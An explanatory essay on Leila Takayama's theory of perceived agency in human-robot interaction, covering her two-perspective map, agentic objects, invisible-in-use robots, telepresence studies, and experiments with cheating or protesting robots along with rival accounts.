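# Leila Takayama on perceived agency: interacting with robots and through them

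## Agency as something people perceive

Perceived agency is how much something seems to an observer to have its own needs, desires and goals, whether or not it has them. The idea is central to the work of Leila Takayama, a researcher in human-robot interaction, the study of how people deal with robots and how to design robots for them. She uses it to explain why the same machine can strike people as a companion, an appliance or a part of their own body. She first sketched the idea in *Making sense of agentic objects and teleoperation* (2009), a two-page conference paper, and gave the full account in *Perspectives on agency* (2011), a book chapter that Springer published in 2012.

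Takayama earned her doctorate in communication at Stanford in 2008 under Clifford Nass, and wrote the chapter at Willow Garage, a robotics company in Menlo Park, California. According to the TUM Institute for Advanced Study, she then worked at GoogleX and became a tenured professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, before joining Robust.AI, which builds warehouse robots. DHL's May 2025 slides, *Collaborative productivity is within reach*, list her as Robust.AI's vice-president for human-robot interaction and design.

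The puzzle behind the chapter came from Nass's own research. In the 1990s he and Byron Reeves reported that people deny treating computers as people, yet respond to them much as they respond to people. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of politeness, whose rules people follow with a computer even though they know it has no feelings, self or human motives. Nass and Youngme Moon later proposed that such responses are mindless, meaning that people apply a social habit without asking whether it fits. Takayama adds a point from the psychologist Richard Nisbett, who argued in 1977 that people often have little or no direct awareness of what caused a response, or even of the response itself. If he is right, people who sincerely say "I don't treat it like a person" are reporting what they believe, which is poor evidence of how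 they behave.

Robots make the puzzle harder to ignore because they have bodies and move around the house. Takayama's recurring example is the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner. One owner hesitated to send their Roomba, "Spot", in for maintenance because they feared the company would return a different one. Other owners never name theirs and think of it as another appliance.

### Leaving open what agency is

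Theorists disagree about which things have agency. The sociologist Bruno Latour attributes it to mundane objects such as door-closers, while others deny that any object has it. Takayama sets the dispute aside and argues that people act on the agency they perceive, whether or not the entity has it, so a researcher who wants to explain their behaviour should study the perception. She compares this with Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also substitutes an observer's judgement for a disputed inner property. A machine passes the test if an observer exchanging text with it cannot tell it from a person.

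Takayama introduces her remark that "agency exists in the eye of the beholder" by declining to make claims about what is objectively real. Her argument requires only that perceived agency is a fact about observers, which researchers can study without settling whether robots really are agents. Taken alone, the remark sounds like a stronger claim about what agency is, which would imply that a robot that fooled everybody was an agent.

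Perceived agency depends on both how a machine behaves and who is watching. Takayama conjectures that a Neato vacuum cleaner, which maps a room and then cleans it in straight lines, may seem more like an agent than a Roomba, which wanders until it hits something. She cites no measurement to support this.

### Two perspectives

Takayama's main distinction is between two perspectives that one person can take on the same robot. The in-the-moment perspective is how a situation seems to someone while they are taking part in it. The reflective perspective is what they believe about the situation when they step back and think about it. Takayama holds that much of the confusion in writing about anthropomorphism comes from failing to distinguish the two.

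Takayama also argues that perception in the moment is largely shaped by bottom-up processes, which start from what reaches the senses, while the reflective view is more often shaped by top-down processes, which start from what a person already knows and expects. Size, loudness and motion can trigger a response before any thought about their source. She compares this to the mother birds that Niko Tinbergen studied, which would roll anything with brown speckles into the nest. The division is only approximate, since some of the cues on her list are not simple. Responding to a sentence as language, for example, takes a good deal of knowledge.

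Takayama draws on Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter using a hammer. While the carpenter is pounding nails, the hammer is "ready-at-hand", meaning that he deals with the nail through it. When he stops to consider its weight and feel, the hammer becomes "present-at-hand", an object in front of him. Takayama matches these two states to the in-the-moment and reflective perspectives, respectively. The comparison fits tools well but fits robots that seem alive poorly. The carpenter stops noticing the hammer as he uses it, so engagement makes it seem less like a separate thing, whereas a Roomba bumping its way out of a corner seems more like a separate thing to the owner watching it. Heidegger's example therefore supports the claim that engagement changes how an object seems, but it covers only cases where the object comes to seem less separate.

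Jackson and Williams describe a rival theory by Daniel Levin and colleagues, in which people's first impulse is to distinguish sharply between human and machine agency. They begin to equate the two only after further thought, for instance when a robot has defied their expectations. Takayama describes the reverse order. She cites earlier work by Levin and Megan Saylor as related to her own distinction but doesn't discuss the order. The two accounts may still be compatible. She describes Levin and Saylor's work as concerned with how people predict what a robot or computer will do next. Prediction already involves thinking, so both of Levin's stages could count as reflective in her terms. If so, people's reflective judgments about agency can differ depending on how long they reflect and on what.

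### The argument, and the Roomba owners

Takayama does not set her argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. People act on how much agency a thing seems to them to have, whatever agency it really has.
2. How much agency it seems to have can differ between the in-the-moment and the reflective perspective.
3. So an owner who cheers on a struggling Roomba and also calls it a mere machine is not being inconsistent.

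Such owners, she writes, "are not weird, hypocritical, or in denial". They behave differently at different times because they take up different orientations.

The phrase "at different times" doesn't fully answer the charge of inconsistency, because many people coax a robot out from under the sofa while saying they know it is only a machine. A better defence is that seeing a robot as trying and believing it is only a machine are different kinds of state. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. That person isn't contradicting themselves, because the look of the lines is not a belief about them. Similarly, a robot can look as if it is trying to someone who believes it is only a machine.

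The first premise is also open to challenge. Takayama mentions pretence as a possible source of social responses to objects, since people who grew up with dolls and pretend tea parties may be playing along with the machine. If the cheering owner is pretending, she is consistent, but her behaviour doesn't follow from perceived agency, just as a child at a pretend tea party doesn't perceive tea. Her response is hardly mindless either. Observing her cheer can't establish whether she is pretending, perceiving agency or responding mindlessly.

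As evidence that one person's in-the-moment and reflective views of a robot's agency can differ, Takayama cites two counts concerning Roombas. Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo found that 7 of the 14 owners in their study formed no social relationship with the robot. Ja-Young Sung and colleagues found no description of intimacy towards a Roomba in 572 of 760 messages, or about three quarters. These figures show that people vary, but not that anyone's two views differ, because neither count compares a person's response during an encounter with the same person's considered belief. The numbers would be the same if half of all owners saw the Roomba as an agent from both perspectives and the other half from neither, and then the distinction would have nothing to explain. Intimacy is also a doubtful measure of perceived agency. One kind of owner in the chapter tells stories of how belligerently "Rosie"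 banged on bedroom doors in the small hours, but shows no attachment to the robot.

That owner's story about last night also poses a difficulty. Takayama counts talking a robot over with friends as reflection, so telling the story is a reflective activity, yet the owner still describes the robot as an agent. The owner may be reliving the moment, but if a researcher can assign each behaviour to whichever perspective fits it, no behaviour could count against the theory. Researchers need a way to tell the perspectives apart that doesn't depend on the response, such as when they take the measurement or whether the person has had time to think.

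The chapter contains better evidence than the Roomba counts. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Johnson, a person interacted with a fuzzy object the size of a beach ball that could move, beep and flash lights. Adults who watched denied believing that the object was a true agent, but still followed its "gaze" when it turned. The denial and the response came from the same people, as the second premise requires. The effect appeared when the object's behaviour depended on what people did, but not when the object merely moved by itself. Responding to people is a more demanding cue than size or noise.

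### The map and its nine examples

Takayama maps the distinction on two axes. The horizontal axis (X) is perceived agency in the moment, or how a thing seems at the time, and the vertical axis (Y) is perceived agency on reflection, or what the observer believes about it. At the high end of each axis, the observer perceives the thing as having needs, desires and goals of its own, as another person does. At zero, the midpoint, it seems to have none, but it may offer the observer possibilities for action, as a tool does. Below zero, it no longer seems separate from the observer but part of their own capacity to act, which Takayama calls the embodied "I can", after the philosopher Drew Leder.

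Three levels on each axis make nine combinations, and she gives one example of each.

| Example | In the moment | On reflection | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | High | High | An independent agent from both perspectives |
| Inert robot | Middle | Middle | A machine that is doing nothing |
| My foot | Low | Low | Part of me from both perspectives |
| My foot when it has fallen asleep | Middle | Low | Feels like an object hanging off the leg, though I know it is mine |
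| Unexpected video of myself | High | Low | Looks like someone else until I recognise myself |
| Autonomous robot | High | Middle | Draws social responses from people who know it is a machine |
| Discreet service worker | Middle | High | Seems like a tool, though I know this is an autonomous individual |
| Expert dance partner | Low | High | We move as one, though I know we are two people |
| Surgeon's teleoperated robot | Low | Middle | Feels like part of the surgeon, who believes it is hospital equipment |

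The first three examples lie on the diagonal, where agency in the moment (X) equals agency on reflection (Y). In the next three, agency is greater in the moment, so X>Y. In the last three, it is greater on reflection, so X<Y. The printed caption for the last group correctly uses the words "less than" but follows them with "X>Y", which contradicts both the text and the placement of the examples.

Takayama gives exactly one example per cell, so she seems to have chosen them to fill the grid. The examples show that every combination is conceivable, but they don't show how common each one is. Some are also better supported than others. The sleeping foot comes from Leder's philosophical description of bodily experience. For the surgeon, Takayama cites an overview of the da Vinci system, a surgical robot operated from a console. An overview of a machine is weak support for a claim about how surgeons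 experience it.

Above zero, the agency scale measures how much of an agent a thing seems to be, but below zero it measures how fully the thing has merged with the observer. The surprising video of me ranks low on reflection because I am not separate from myself, even though I have as many needs and goals as anybody. The dance partner ranks low in the moment for a similar reason, since two people dancing well seem to each other to share goals rather than lack them. The scale joins these two quantities at zero, but it is not obvious that they must trade off. A guide dog might well seem wilful and feel like an extension of its owner in the same minute, and a single point on the map cannot record both.

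For design purposes, Takayama usefully treats two engineering aims as movements in opposite directions from the same neutral tool. A designer can move a robot to the right, towards being an agentic object, which people respond to in the moment as an agent even though, on reflection, they believe it is only an object. Or the designer can move it to the left, until it is invisible-in-use, so familiar and reliable that its user attends to the task rather than the tool. She asks designers to decide first whose agency matters most, the user's or the machine's.

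### Whether a perception can be mistaken

Takayama's definition of perceived agency does not depend on whether the perception is correct. If someone mistakes a remotely controlled robot for an autonomous one, the robot seems to have goals of its own, so its perceived agency is high. Takayama can record that a person's two perspectives disagree, but not that either is false; she writes that the truth of reflective perceptions is irrelevant to her purpose. She was not neutral everywhere. The abstract of her talk *Perceptions of Agency in Human-robot Interactions* (2016) contrasts people's behaviour with the "rational belief" that robots are just machines, which implies that the reflective view is correct.

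Jackson and Williams offer a definition with conditions that a thing can fail to meet. Borrowing from work by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders on moral agency, they require three properties:

- Interactivity: the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without this being a direct response to an interaction.
- Adaptability: interactions can change the rules by which it moves from state to state, as in learning.

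Whether something has these properties depends on what Jackson and Williams call a level of abstraction, the set of observable features used to describe it. A user observes a robot's movement, voice and shape. At that level, the robot can pass all three tests and is then an agent. Its developer also sees the algorithms, and knows that the apparent learning is only stored values being updated under fixed rules. At the developer's level, the robot is not adaptable and so is not an agent. Jackson and Williams propose reading "perceived" agency as agency at the user's level and "actual" agency as agency at the developer's.

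Jackson and Williams use the example of SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks over several months. It moved by itself, but a hidden operator picked its destinations, controlled its head and mouth, and chose its lines from prepared scripts. SnackBot is an agent at the customer's level but not at the developer's, although the whole system, including the operator, might be one. Jackson and Williams also describe a level in between, where people know which parts make up the system but not how each part works. At that level, a remotely controlled robot is not an agent in its own right, so a customer who learns about the operator has a definite reason to revise their judgement. Someone who takes a doll for an agent is wrong even at the user's level, because a doll does not show the required behaviour. Takayama's definition gives no grounds for correcting either the customer or the person who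 takes the doll for an agent.

Their account is not necessarily better than Takayama's, because the two may not describe the same thing. They deliberately leave out goals and intentions because a user cannot observe them, but seeming to have goals is central to what Takayama wants to capture. By their criteria, even changing a thermostat's setting can count as adaptability at some level of abstraction.

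Takayama could also reply with a case she describes for another reason. A PR2, Willow Garage's research robot, hands a bottle of beer to Jon, one of the developers of the code that lets it do so. Jon has a developer's knowledge of the robot, yet Takayama writes that it can feel very much like an agent as he takes the bottle. If a person can know the algorithms and still have this experience, then perceived agency is not simply a result of missing information, and "agency at the user's level" mistranslates it. Jackson and Williams might answer that Jon, with his hand out, attends only to what a user would see and so moves briefly to the user's level. That is plausible, but they would be conceding that one person can shift between standpoints while knowing the same things, which is what Takayama set out to describe. The case is an anecdote, and she reports no measurement of what Jon felt.

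Takayama's definition doesn't need a test for error when it is used to explain behaviour. It is not enough for questions such as blame, which depend on who really made a decision. Jackson and Williams don't resolve those questions either, because they deliberately separate agency from responsibility.

### What the map simplifies

Takayama concedes that the two perspectives are not always separate. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch describe mindful reflection during an activity, and Donald Schön distinguishes reflection-in-action from reflection afterwards. She calls these hybrids and answers that both ideas presuppose that the perspectives are usually separate in time. That may be right, but with robots, hybrids may be ordinary. A developer who takes a beer from his own robot while watching for bugs, for example, has both perspectives at once.

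She also concedes that any single dimension leaves things out. People shift easily between levels of perceived agency, as the carpenter does with his hammer, and some cases blur the line between agent and tool. Her example is the butler, who anticipates needs so well that he hardly seems to be there. Krummheuer (2015) makes this shifting the main point and argues that a technology's agency arises in what people do with it, rather than being built in, and can change from moment to moment within one activity. On that view, a robot has no fixed position on the map, and "autonomous robot: high, middle" describes it only at one moment. Takayama could accept most of this, since she offers the map as a source of ideas for designers, not as a classification of machines. Slides from a guest lecture (Takayama, 2017) show only a single line of "apparent agency" that runs from invisible-in-use, through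 "just a tool", to the agentic object, with no reflective axis.

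## Robots met as agents

Takayama calls something an agentic object if people perceive it as an agent in the moment but are likely, on reflection, to regard it as just an object. The word "likely" makes the definition a claim about most observers, so a vacuum cleaner can still be an agentic object for everybody else even if its owner sincerely believes it has feelings. Takayama's examples include robots and "smart" rooms, as well as automatic doors, dustbins, taps and staplers.

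Automatic doors are a good test because hardly anybody believes, on reflection, that a door wants anything, so the only open question is whether people perceive it as an agent in the moment. Takayama, citing her 2008 work with the designer Wendy Ju, argues that they do. An automatic door opens much as a doorman would open it. People take this as an invitation, which they accept by going in or refuse by walking past, and they feel welcomed or offended depending on how the door behaves.

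A person accepting a door's invitation looks the same as a person using any opening, such as a door wedged open with a brick. Taking offence is better evidence that someone is treating the door as an agent, since it is hard to be offended by an opening. A door therefore qualifies most clearly as an "agentic object" when it does something unwelcome. A shopper who uses the same supermarket entrance every day probably notices the door as little as a carpenter notices his hammer, until the morning it stays shut. If so, "agentic object" describes what a door can be during an encounter, not a kind of door.

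Takayama also quotes Latour's complaint that automatic doors discriminate against the very small, the very old and anyone carrying packages. This is agency in another sense, the effect objects have on what people do. A door that closes too fast keeps out a man with a parcel whether or not he perceives it as an agent, so the example isn't evidence about perceived agency.

### Interacting and describing

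For Takayama, interacting with an object as an agent goes further than describing it in human terms. People describe even very simple things in human terms. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) recounts Albert Michotte's finding that when one square moved quickly away from another that was approaching it, viewers perceived both as alive and as having desires. The impression ended when the movement did. Michotte's viewers only had to watch and report, whereas a person at a door has to act based on what they think the door is doing.

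How people describe a robot is also weak evidence of what they believe about it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses the claim that someone can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that the robot really has beliefs. "It wants emptying" may just be a short way of saying that the dustbin is full. Researchers can learn how people talk by counting such remarks, but they need another measure to learn how the machine seems to people or what people believe about it.

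### What makes a robot seem more of an agent

According to Takayama, an object seems more like an agent in the moment when its behaviour depends on what other people do, when it behaves in a humanlike way, or when it acts against the user's wishes.

Takayama's evidence about responsiveness comes from Susan Johnson's fuzzy blob, whose "gaze" adults followed while denying that it was an agent. Johnson studied infants and adults, and concluded that both treat an unfamiliar self-moving object as having attention, goals and the ability to communicate if it has a face, or if it responds to things they already know to be agents. However, observers saw the blob respond to a person and also saw the person treat it as worth talking to, and either could have been the cue. An experiment in which the person ignored the blob's well-timed beeps would separate the two.

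Most of the evidence on humanlike behaviour shows that it is useful. Takayama reports that Bilge Mutlu and colleagues used familiar patterns of eye gaze to help people recall more of a story told by ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot. In a six-week trial, Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal compared Autom, a robotic weight-loss coach, with a computer running the same software and with a paper log. People tracked their calories and exercise for twice as long with the robot. The computer is a good control because the main difference between it and the robot is the robot's body and movements. But how long people kept records doesn't measure whether the coach seemed to them to have goals.

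Takayama's own experiment on animated behaviour has a similar limit, since its aim was readability, meaning that people can tell what a robot is doing and predict what it will do next. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, the Pixar animator Doug Dooley and Ju borrowed two techniques from animation. In 2011 they showed online videos to 273 people. Some viewers saw the robot show forethought before it acted, and some saw it react to the outcome. Every viewer saw it both succeed and fail. Forethought and reactions both improved people's perceptions of the robot. Readability overlaps with perceived agency, since a robot that pauses before a closed door seems to be considering it, but the floor display in a lift is perfectly readable without seeming to want anything.

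What people hear beforehand also affects how they judge a robot. In 2010 Steffi Paepcke and Takayama gave 24 people either high or low expectations of a robotic pet, either an AIBO dog or a Pleo dinosaur. Those with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. Each of the four groups had only about six people, and competence is again not the same as agency. Still, the result suggests that ratings taken after an encounter partly reflect what people expected.

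A humanlike shape may matter less than humanlike behaviour. For *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues asked students to command a robot to knock down three towers of cans. Just beforehand, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, had finished the red tower and expressed pride in it. When told to topple that tower, the participant's robot objected, first by pointing out who had built it and eventually by sobbing and saying "Please, no!" For some participants this robot was another Nao, and for others a modified iRobot Create, a wheeled machine with no human shape. A hidden operator ran the interaction.

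In the end, 11 of the 14 people with the wheeled robot had the red tower knocked down, as did 9 of the 13 with the humanoid. The difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in how much the robot seemed like a person, a computer or a remotely controlled system. Briggs and colleagues read this as support for the view that behaviour matters more than appearance, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from 27 people. When the robot protested, 8 of the 13 people with the humanoid switched away from the red tower, compared with 5 of the 14 with the wheeled robot. A real difference of that size would be important, and a sample this small can't rule it out. The experiment also can't measure the effect of protesting, because both robots protested in the same words and there was no silent robot for comparison.

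The experiment raises a harder problem for Takayama's claim that people act on the agency they perceive. Participants who spared the tower did not rate the robot as significantly more of an agent than those who knocked it down. Of the six who explained why they spared it, five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease, and one doubted that the robot would ever obey. Others thought the robot had some autonomy but should still do as it was told. Perceived agency may be only one of several influences on behaviour, and people's views about what robots are for may often outweigh it. However, participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so their answers may not reflect how the robot seemed to them while it was sobbing.

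### Robots that cheat and disagree

Takayama argues that people notice another's agency most when it pushes against their own. Someone who refuses you is more noticeable than someone who agrees with everything you say. Her main evidence is an experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues (2010), in which people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot. Hart, one of the experimenters, describes three conditions in the lecture slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In the first, Nico played fairly. In the second, it announced on three rounds that it had won when it had lost or tied. In the third, it made the same false announcement on three rounds and also changed its hand to the winning sign. People took the false announcement alone for a malfunction, but they took the changed hand for cheating, became more engaged, and attributed more agency to the robot.

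Both kinds of cheat deny the player a fair result, so opposition can't be the whole explanation. The robot also looks as if it changes its hand to achieve a goal. A later experiment by Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues (2015) supports this reading. Their robot changed its hand to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie, and people were most likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. Litoiu and colleagues proposed that humans have an evolved detector for cheats. Yasuda and colleagues raise a simpler possibility, that people tend to blame bad outcomes on something outside themselves, which in this game is most obviously the robot.

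Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any breach of manners would have the same effect. Eighty people played 30 rounds against a Nao. On its first two losses between rounds 11 and 20, the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player or simply stretched its hand as a control, depending on the condition. All three breaches drew strong emotional reactions. Players who met the cheating robot spoke 35% of all their words in those two rounds, compared with 15% for the insult, 10% for the swearing and 7% for the stretch. Two coders who did not know the conditions then read the players' written descriptions, and only the cheating robot was described as significantly more of an agent than the control.

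That does not show that cheating has a special effect, because the written descriptions of the cheating robot did not differ significantly from those of the swearing or insulting one. Cheating also differed from the other breaches in ways unrelated to norms. The robot repeated the same curse or insult word for word, but its cheat depended on what the player had just thrown. The result may therefore be due as much to responsiveness, which mattered with Johnson's blob, as to opposition.

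Being the victim of the cheating may also matter. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of a game of Battleship in which a human or a Nao either played fairly or moved a ship out of the line of fire. They analysed answers from 179 viewers, who rated how intentional the player seemed on a seven-point scale. Cheating raised the human's score from 5.02 to 5.81 and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. The viewers were not being cheated themselves, so the smaller increase for the robot fits Takayama's distinction between interacting with an object and interpreting it from outside. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the game and the measure also differed from those in the rock-paper-scissors experiments.

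Disagreement is a milder kind of opposition. Takayama, Victoria Groom and Nass (2009) had 40 people work with a robot on a desert survival task. The robot either always agreed with them or sometimes disagreed, and its voice came either from its body or from a separate box. People changed their answers more often when the robot disagreed. They felt more positive towards the disagreeing robot when its voice came from the box, and towards the agreeing robot when its voice came from its body. Moving the voice may have made the objection seem to come less from the robot. If so, designers can make a robot's opposition easier to accept by making the robot seem less like its source.

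### What kind of "as if"

Takayama leaves open whether people respond to objects as agents automatically, perhaps because of our evolutionary inheritance, or by pretending. If the response is automatic, the robot seems to be an agent before the person can choose how to see it, whereas a person who is pretending knows throughout that it is a machine and plays along.

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) develop the idea of pretence into a full theory, proposing that people understand a social robot as they understand a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy, as the depiction of a character. They argue that any depiction involves three scenes. For Michelangelo's *David*, the first is a piece of marble in Florence, the second is the statue, which consists of those features of the marble that depict something, and the third is David preparing to fight Goliath,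 as the viewer imagines him. ASIMO is likewise a machine made of metal and plastic, a prop shaped like a person, and a character who likes kicking footballs. The audience of a play set in Denmark imagines being there, whereas people imagine a robot's character as present in the room with them, where they can talk to him.

Clark and Fischer open with a robot called Smooth, which offered water to three Danish adults. One of the three, called Beth in the paper, took a glass. When Smooth said "Cheers!" she raised the glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and could not drink. Then, still smiling at it, she began talking to her companions in Danish, which Smooth had not used. That would have been rude to a human waiter. Clark and Fischer argue that she switched between treating Smooth as a character and treating it as a prop, and that she ignored the missing arms as a theatre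 audience ignores a painted backdrop.

On Clark and Fischer's account, people can respond to the character while staying aware of the machine. Takayama holds that the in-the-moment and reflective perspectives usually occur at different times and treats their overlap as a special case, whereas Clark and Fischer treat it as normal. Their theory also changes what perceived agency would mean, because Beth would be imagining a character who has agency rather than perceiving agency in Smooth.

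The theory offers a neat explanation of some confusing interviews. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) questioned 90 children and teenagers after they had spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie, so at least 49% said both. Clark and Fischer point out that "Robovie" can refer to the character, who might have feelings, or to the machine, which somebody might sell. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% would not commit themselves, and some described it as in between. Clark and Fischer count this as support too, but it fits at least as well with a possibility raised by Severson and Carlson (2010), that children are not pretending when they attribute minds to robots and that such machines are becoming a new category of thing.

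In a published reply, Malle and Zhao (2023) separate two claims that Clark and Fischer conflate: that robots are depictions, and that people conceive of them as depictions. Much of the evidence supports only the first claim. For example, manufacturers give robots names, faces and the shapes of pets, which shows what they want customers to imagine but not whether customers imagine it. Other commentators objected that people already treat robots as a category of their own, and that partly automatic processes shape how people talk to robots more than Clark and Fischer's theory allows.

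Johnson's blob is hard for Clark and Fischer to explain. Nobody had introduced it as a character, it resembled no familiar creature, and infants who follow a blob's "gaze" are probably not knowingly taking part in a fiction. Beth's toast is just as hard to explain as a purely automatic response, since such a response should not stop as soon as she has something to say to her friends. The automatic account may be right about behaviour like gaze-following, and Clark and Fischer's about behaviour like clinking glasses.

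### One minute with a toy robot

In *When a Robot Comes to Life*, Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022) show how quickly such switches happen. They analysed 60 seconds of video in which a Swedish family played with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot that recognises faces and is run from a phone. They used conversation analysis to examine how each participant treated what had just happened, without making claims about what anyone privately thought. They found five forms of agency and non-agency in that minute.

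The robot Cozmo rolled up to a young man called Niklas and said his name, and he replied "yeah, hello". Pelikan and colleagues call this "autonomous" agency, in quotation marks because people had switched the robot on and given it the name. It lasted only until the greeting ended, when Niklas looked back at the phone. Next, a teenager called Oskar typed in his sister Selma's name and had Cozmo scan her face. The robot called her "Se-ma", and she looked from Cozmo to her brother and laughed with him. This was hybrid agency, because Oskar had launched the action but did not fully control how the robot performed it.

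Selma then held out her fist for Cozmo to bump, and nothing happened. Oskar explained that it didn't want to. "But I want", she answered, and kept trying. Pelikan and colleagues call this ascribed agency. By describing Cozmo in human terms, Oskar turned its failure to respond into a refusal and kept the game going. Cozmo's sound designer told the researchers that the team had built in mistakes so that real failures would blend in with the robot's character. This complicates Takayama's point about opposition, because a robot can seem to resist its user by doing nothing if somebody present attributes a motive to it.

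Finally, Niklas covered and uncovered Cozmo's "eyes" with a finger to see whether it would react, treating it as a potential agent. Selma pointed out the little camera below the eyes, and for that moment Cozmo was merely an object.

The study covers one episode with one toy, and cannot show whether Niklas's "hello" was automatic or playful. It does rule out any theory that people first decide what a robot is and then act accordingly. Krummheuer had already argued that a technology's agency can change from moment to moment, and here Cozmo's changed several times in a minute without anyone seeming to find this odd. Cozmo's agency also depended heavily on other people. Oskar typed the name, positioned the robot and spoke for it when it failed, so an experiment that puts one person alone with one robot leaves out much of what made Cozmo seem alive.

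### Telling the accounts apart

Pretending takes attention, so counting backwards while playing with a robot should make people respond to it less socially if the pretence account is right, but not if the automatic account is right. People can also stop pretending when asked, so if adults still follow the blob's "gaze" after being told to ignore it, and when following it costs them money, pretence is not the reason.

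Researchers could also test Clark and Fischer's theory by asking separately whether the character Robovie has feelings and whether the machine does. If people have been thinking of Robovie as a depiction, most of the "in between" answers should disappear, because the questions would match distinctions people already draw. If robots are becoming a new category, the uncertainty should remain however carefully the interviewer words the questions.

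To test Takayama's framework, researchers need both an immediate response and a stated belief from the same person about the same robot. Li, Terfurth, Woller and Wiese came close in 2022, when they compared explicit measures, which ask people whether they see a mind in a robot, with implicit measures, which assess this without asking. The two did not correlate. That would be expected if the in-the-moment and reflective perspectives vary independently, but an unreliable implicit measure would produce the same result. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to show that each measure gives stable scores for the same person, and then change the scores on one without changing the other, for example by making the robot more responsive while telling people exactly how it works.

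## Robots used as extensions of the operator

When people stop noticing a robot they operate, Takayama calls it invisible-in-use. In *Seeing the Invisible* (2004), Heer and Khooshabeh had already used "invisibility-in-use" to mean dealing with tools "largely free of conscious monitoring".

The idea is older than computers. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the example of a blind man's cane, which becomes part of how he perceives the world. Michael Polanyi made the same point about probes. A practised user feels what the tip touches rather than the probe in the hand. The psychologist James Gibson called the car a physical extension of the driver's body. A driver says "I can go 65 miles per hour", but can park the car and walk away without feeling that anything is missing.

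Takayama argues that making a robot invisible-in-use improves the user's sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. Her account links this to perceived agency, which concerns how the robot seems, because a robot that no longer seems separate should make the user feel they are acting directly.

She derives several conditions for this from the examples on her map. A foot that has fallen asleep has stopped working properly, so a tool must be reliable. An unexpected video of oneself looks like a stranger, so she concludes that a robot should respond to its operator without perceptible delay. She takes two more conditions, predictability and synchrony with the person's goals, from the example of the dance partner. Her engineering example of synchrony is BLEEX, a Berkeley exoskeleton that helps people carry heavy loads. Its designers first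 measured how people walk, so that the machine could sense the wearer's stride and support it.

For *Toward making robots invisible-in-use* (2011), Takayama also interviewed 19 people and surveyed 46 about tools that had become invisible to them, and asked six riders about working with horses. People named cars, mobile phones, computers, pens and contact lenses. Recurring themes were reliability, predictability, consistency, familiarity and a sense of control. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) supports part of this list, citing experiments in which the timing, predictability and alignment of a system's actions affected whether people felt in control.

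The interviews and surveys are weaker evidence than they look. To name a tool they don't notice, people have to stop and think about it, so their answers describe the experience on reflection rather than as it happens. A sense of control is also one of Takayama's conditions, yet it is almost the same as the benefit she expects. Her interviews can't establish whether feeling in control causes people to stop noticing a tool or results from the tool no longer getting in their way.

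### A body at the office

Takayama's main example of a robot as an extension of a person is the telepresence robot, a videoconferencing screen on a base that someone drives remotely. The driver is called the pilot, and the people around the robot are called locals. One pilot, Dallas, lived more than 1,500 miles from his office and had gone to work through a telepresence robot every day for over a year. Many of his colleagues called it "Dallasbot", which is evidence of how they saw the robot, but not of how he saw it.

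Lee and Takayama studied both pilots and locals in *Now, I Have a Body* (2011). People at three companies in the San Francisco Bay Area had used an early telepresence robot called the Texai for 2 to 18 months. Lee and Takayama interviewed 20 people at the company that had used it longest, observed pilots at work, and surveyed 54 people across all three companies. The title comes from a pilot who said he had felt handicapped at work without a body.

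Several pilots reacted to what happened to the robot as if it had happened to them. When a local kept turning one pilot's volume up and down during a meeting, the pilot felt that "my personal space was being invaded". People don't normally ask permission before turning down a conference call, but survey respondents rated asking the pilot to change the volume as more polite than pressing the robot's buttons (5.13 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale).

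However, the robot was far from invisible to its pilots. They complained most often about driving, which they found slow rather than difficult. When they moved down a corridor with a colleague, they had to divide their attention between steering and the conversation. One pilot felt disabled because the robot had no arms to open doors. Others didn't know that locals had put hats and moustaches on their robots until somebody told them or they saw a photograph.

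Malfunctions also embarrassed some pilots, and some withdrew from company when the robot was unreliable. Takayama's account doesn't predict this. If a failing tool turns back into a mere object, like the sleeping foot, its failures should feel like the machine's. Other pilots' behavior fits the account better, since they moved to another Texai and left the faulty one behind. But pilots could be embarrassed only if the robot still represented them in front of their colleagues. A robot can therefore stand for its pilot socially even when the pilot is struggling to use it.

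Some locals hesitated to touch the robot, while others rested their feet on its base. When the robot was too loud, locals tended to say that the pilot was too loud, although the pilot couldn't hear how loud it was. Lee and Takayama ask who is at fault when such a robot damages something, and whether the answer changes if the robot steers itself around obstacles.

The interviews took place at the company that had developed the Texai, and four of the interviewees had worked on it. The pilot with 18 months' experience had helped build it for his own use, which may have affected how he felt about it.

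### "I Am My Robot"

In *I Am My Robot* (2009), Groom, Takayama, Ochi and Nass tested the effect of building a robot. Fifty-six people each assembled a Lego robot, either a humanoid or a car. They then operated a robot of the same form, believing either that they had built it or that somebody else had.

The researchers measured how much people extended themselves into the robot, meaning how much they treated it as part of themselves. Each person rated themselves and the robot on a set of personality traits, and a smaller difference between the two sets of ratings counted as more self-extension. People extended themselves further into the car than into the humanoid (average differences of 3.90 and 4.26), and further into a robot they believed they had built than into one they believed somebody else had built (3.81 and 4.35).

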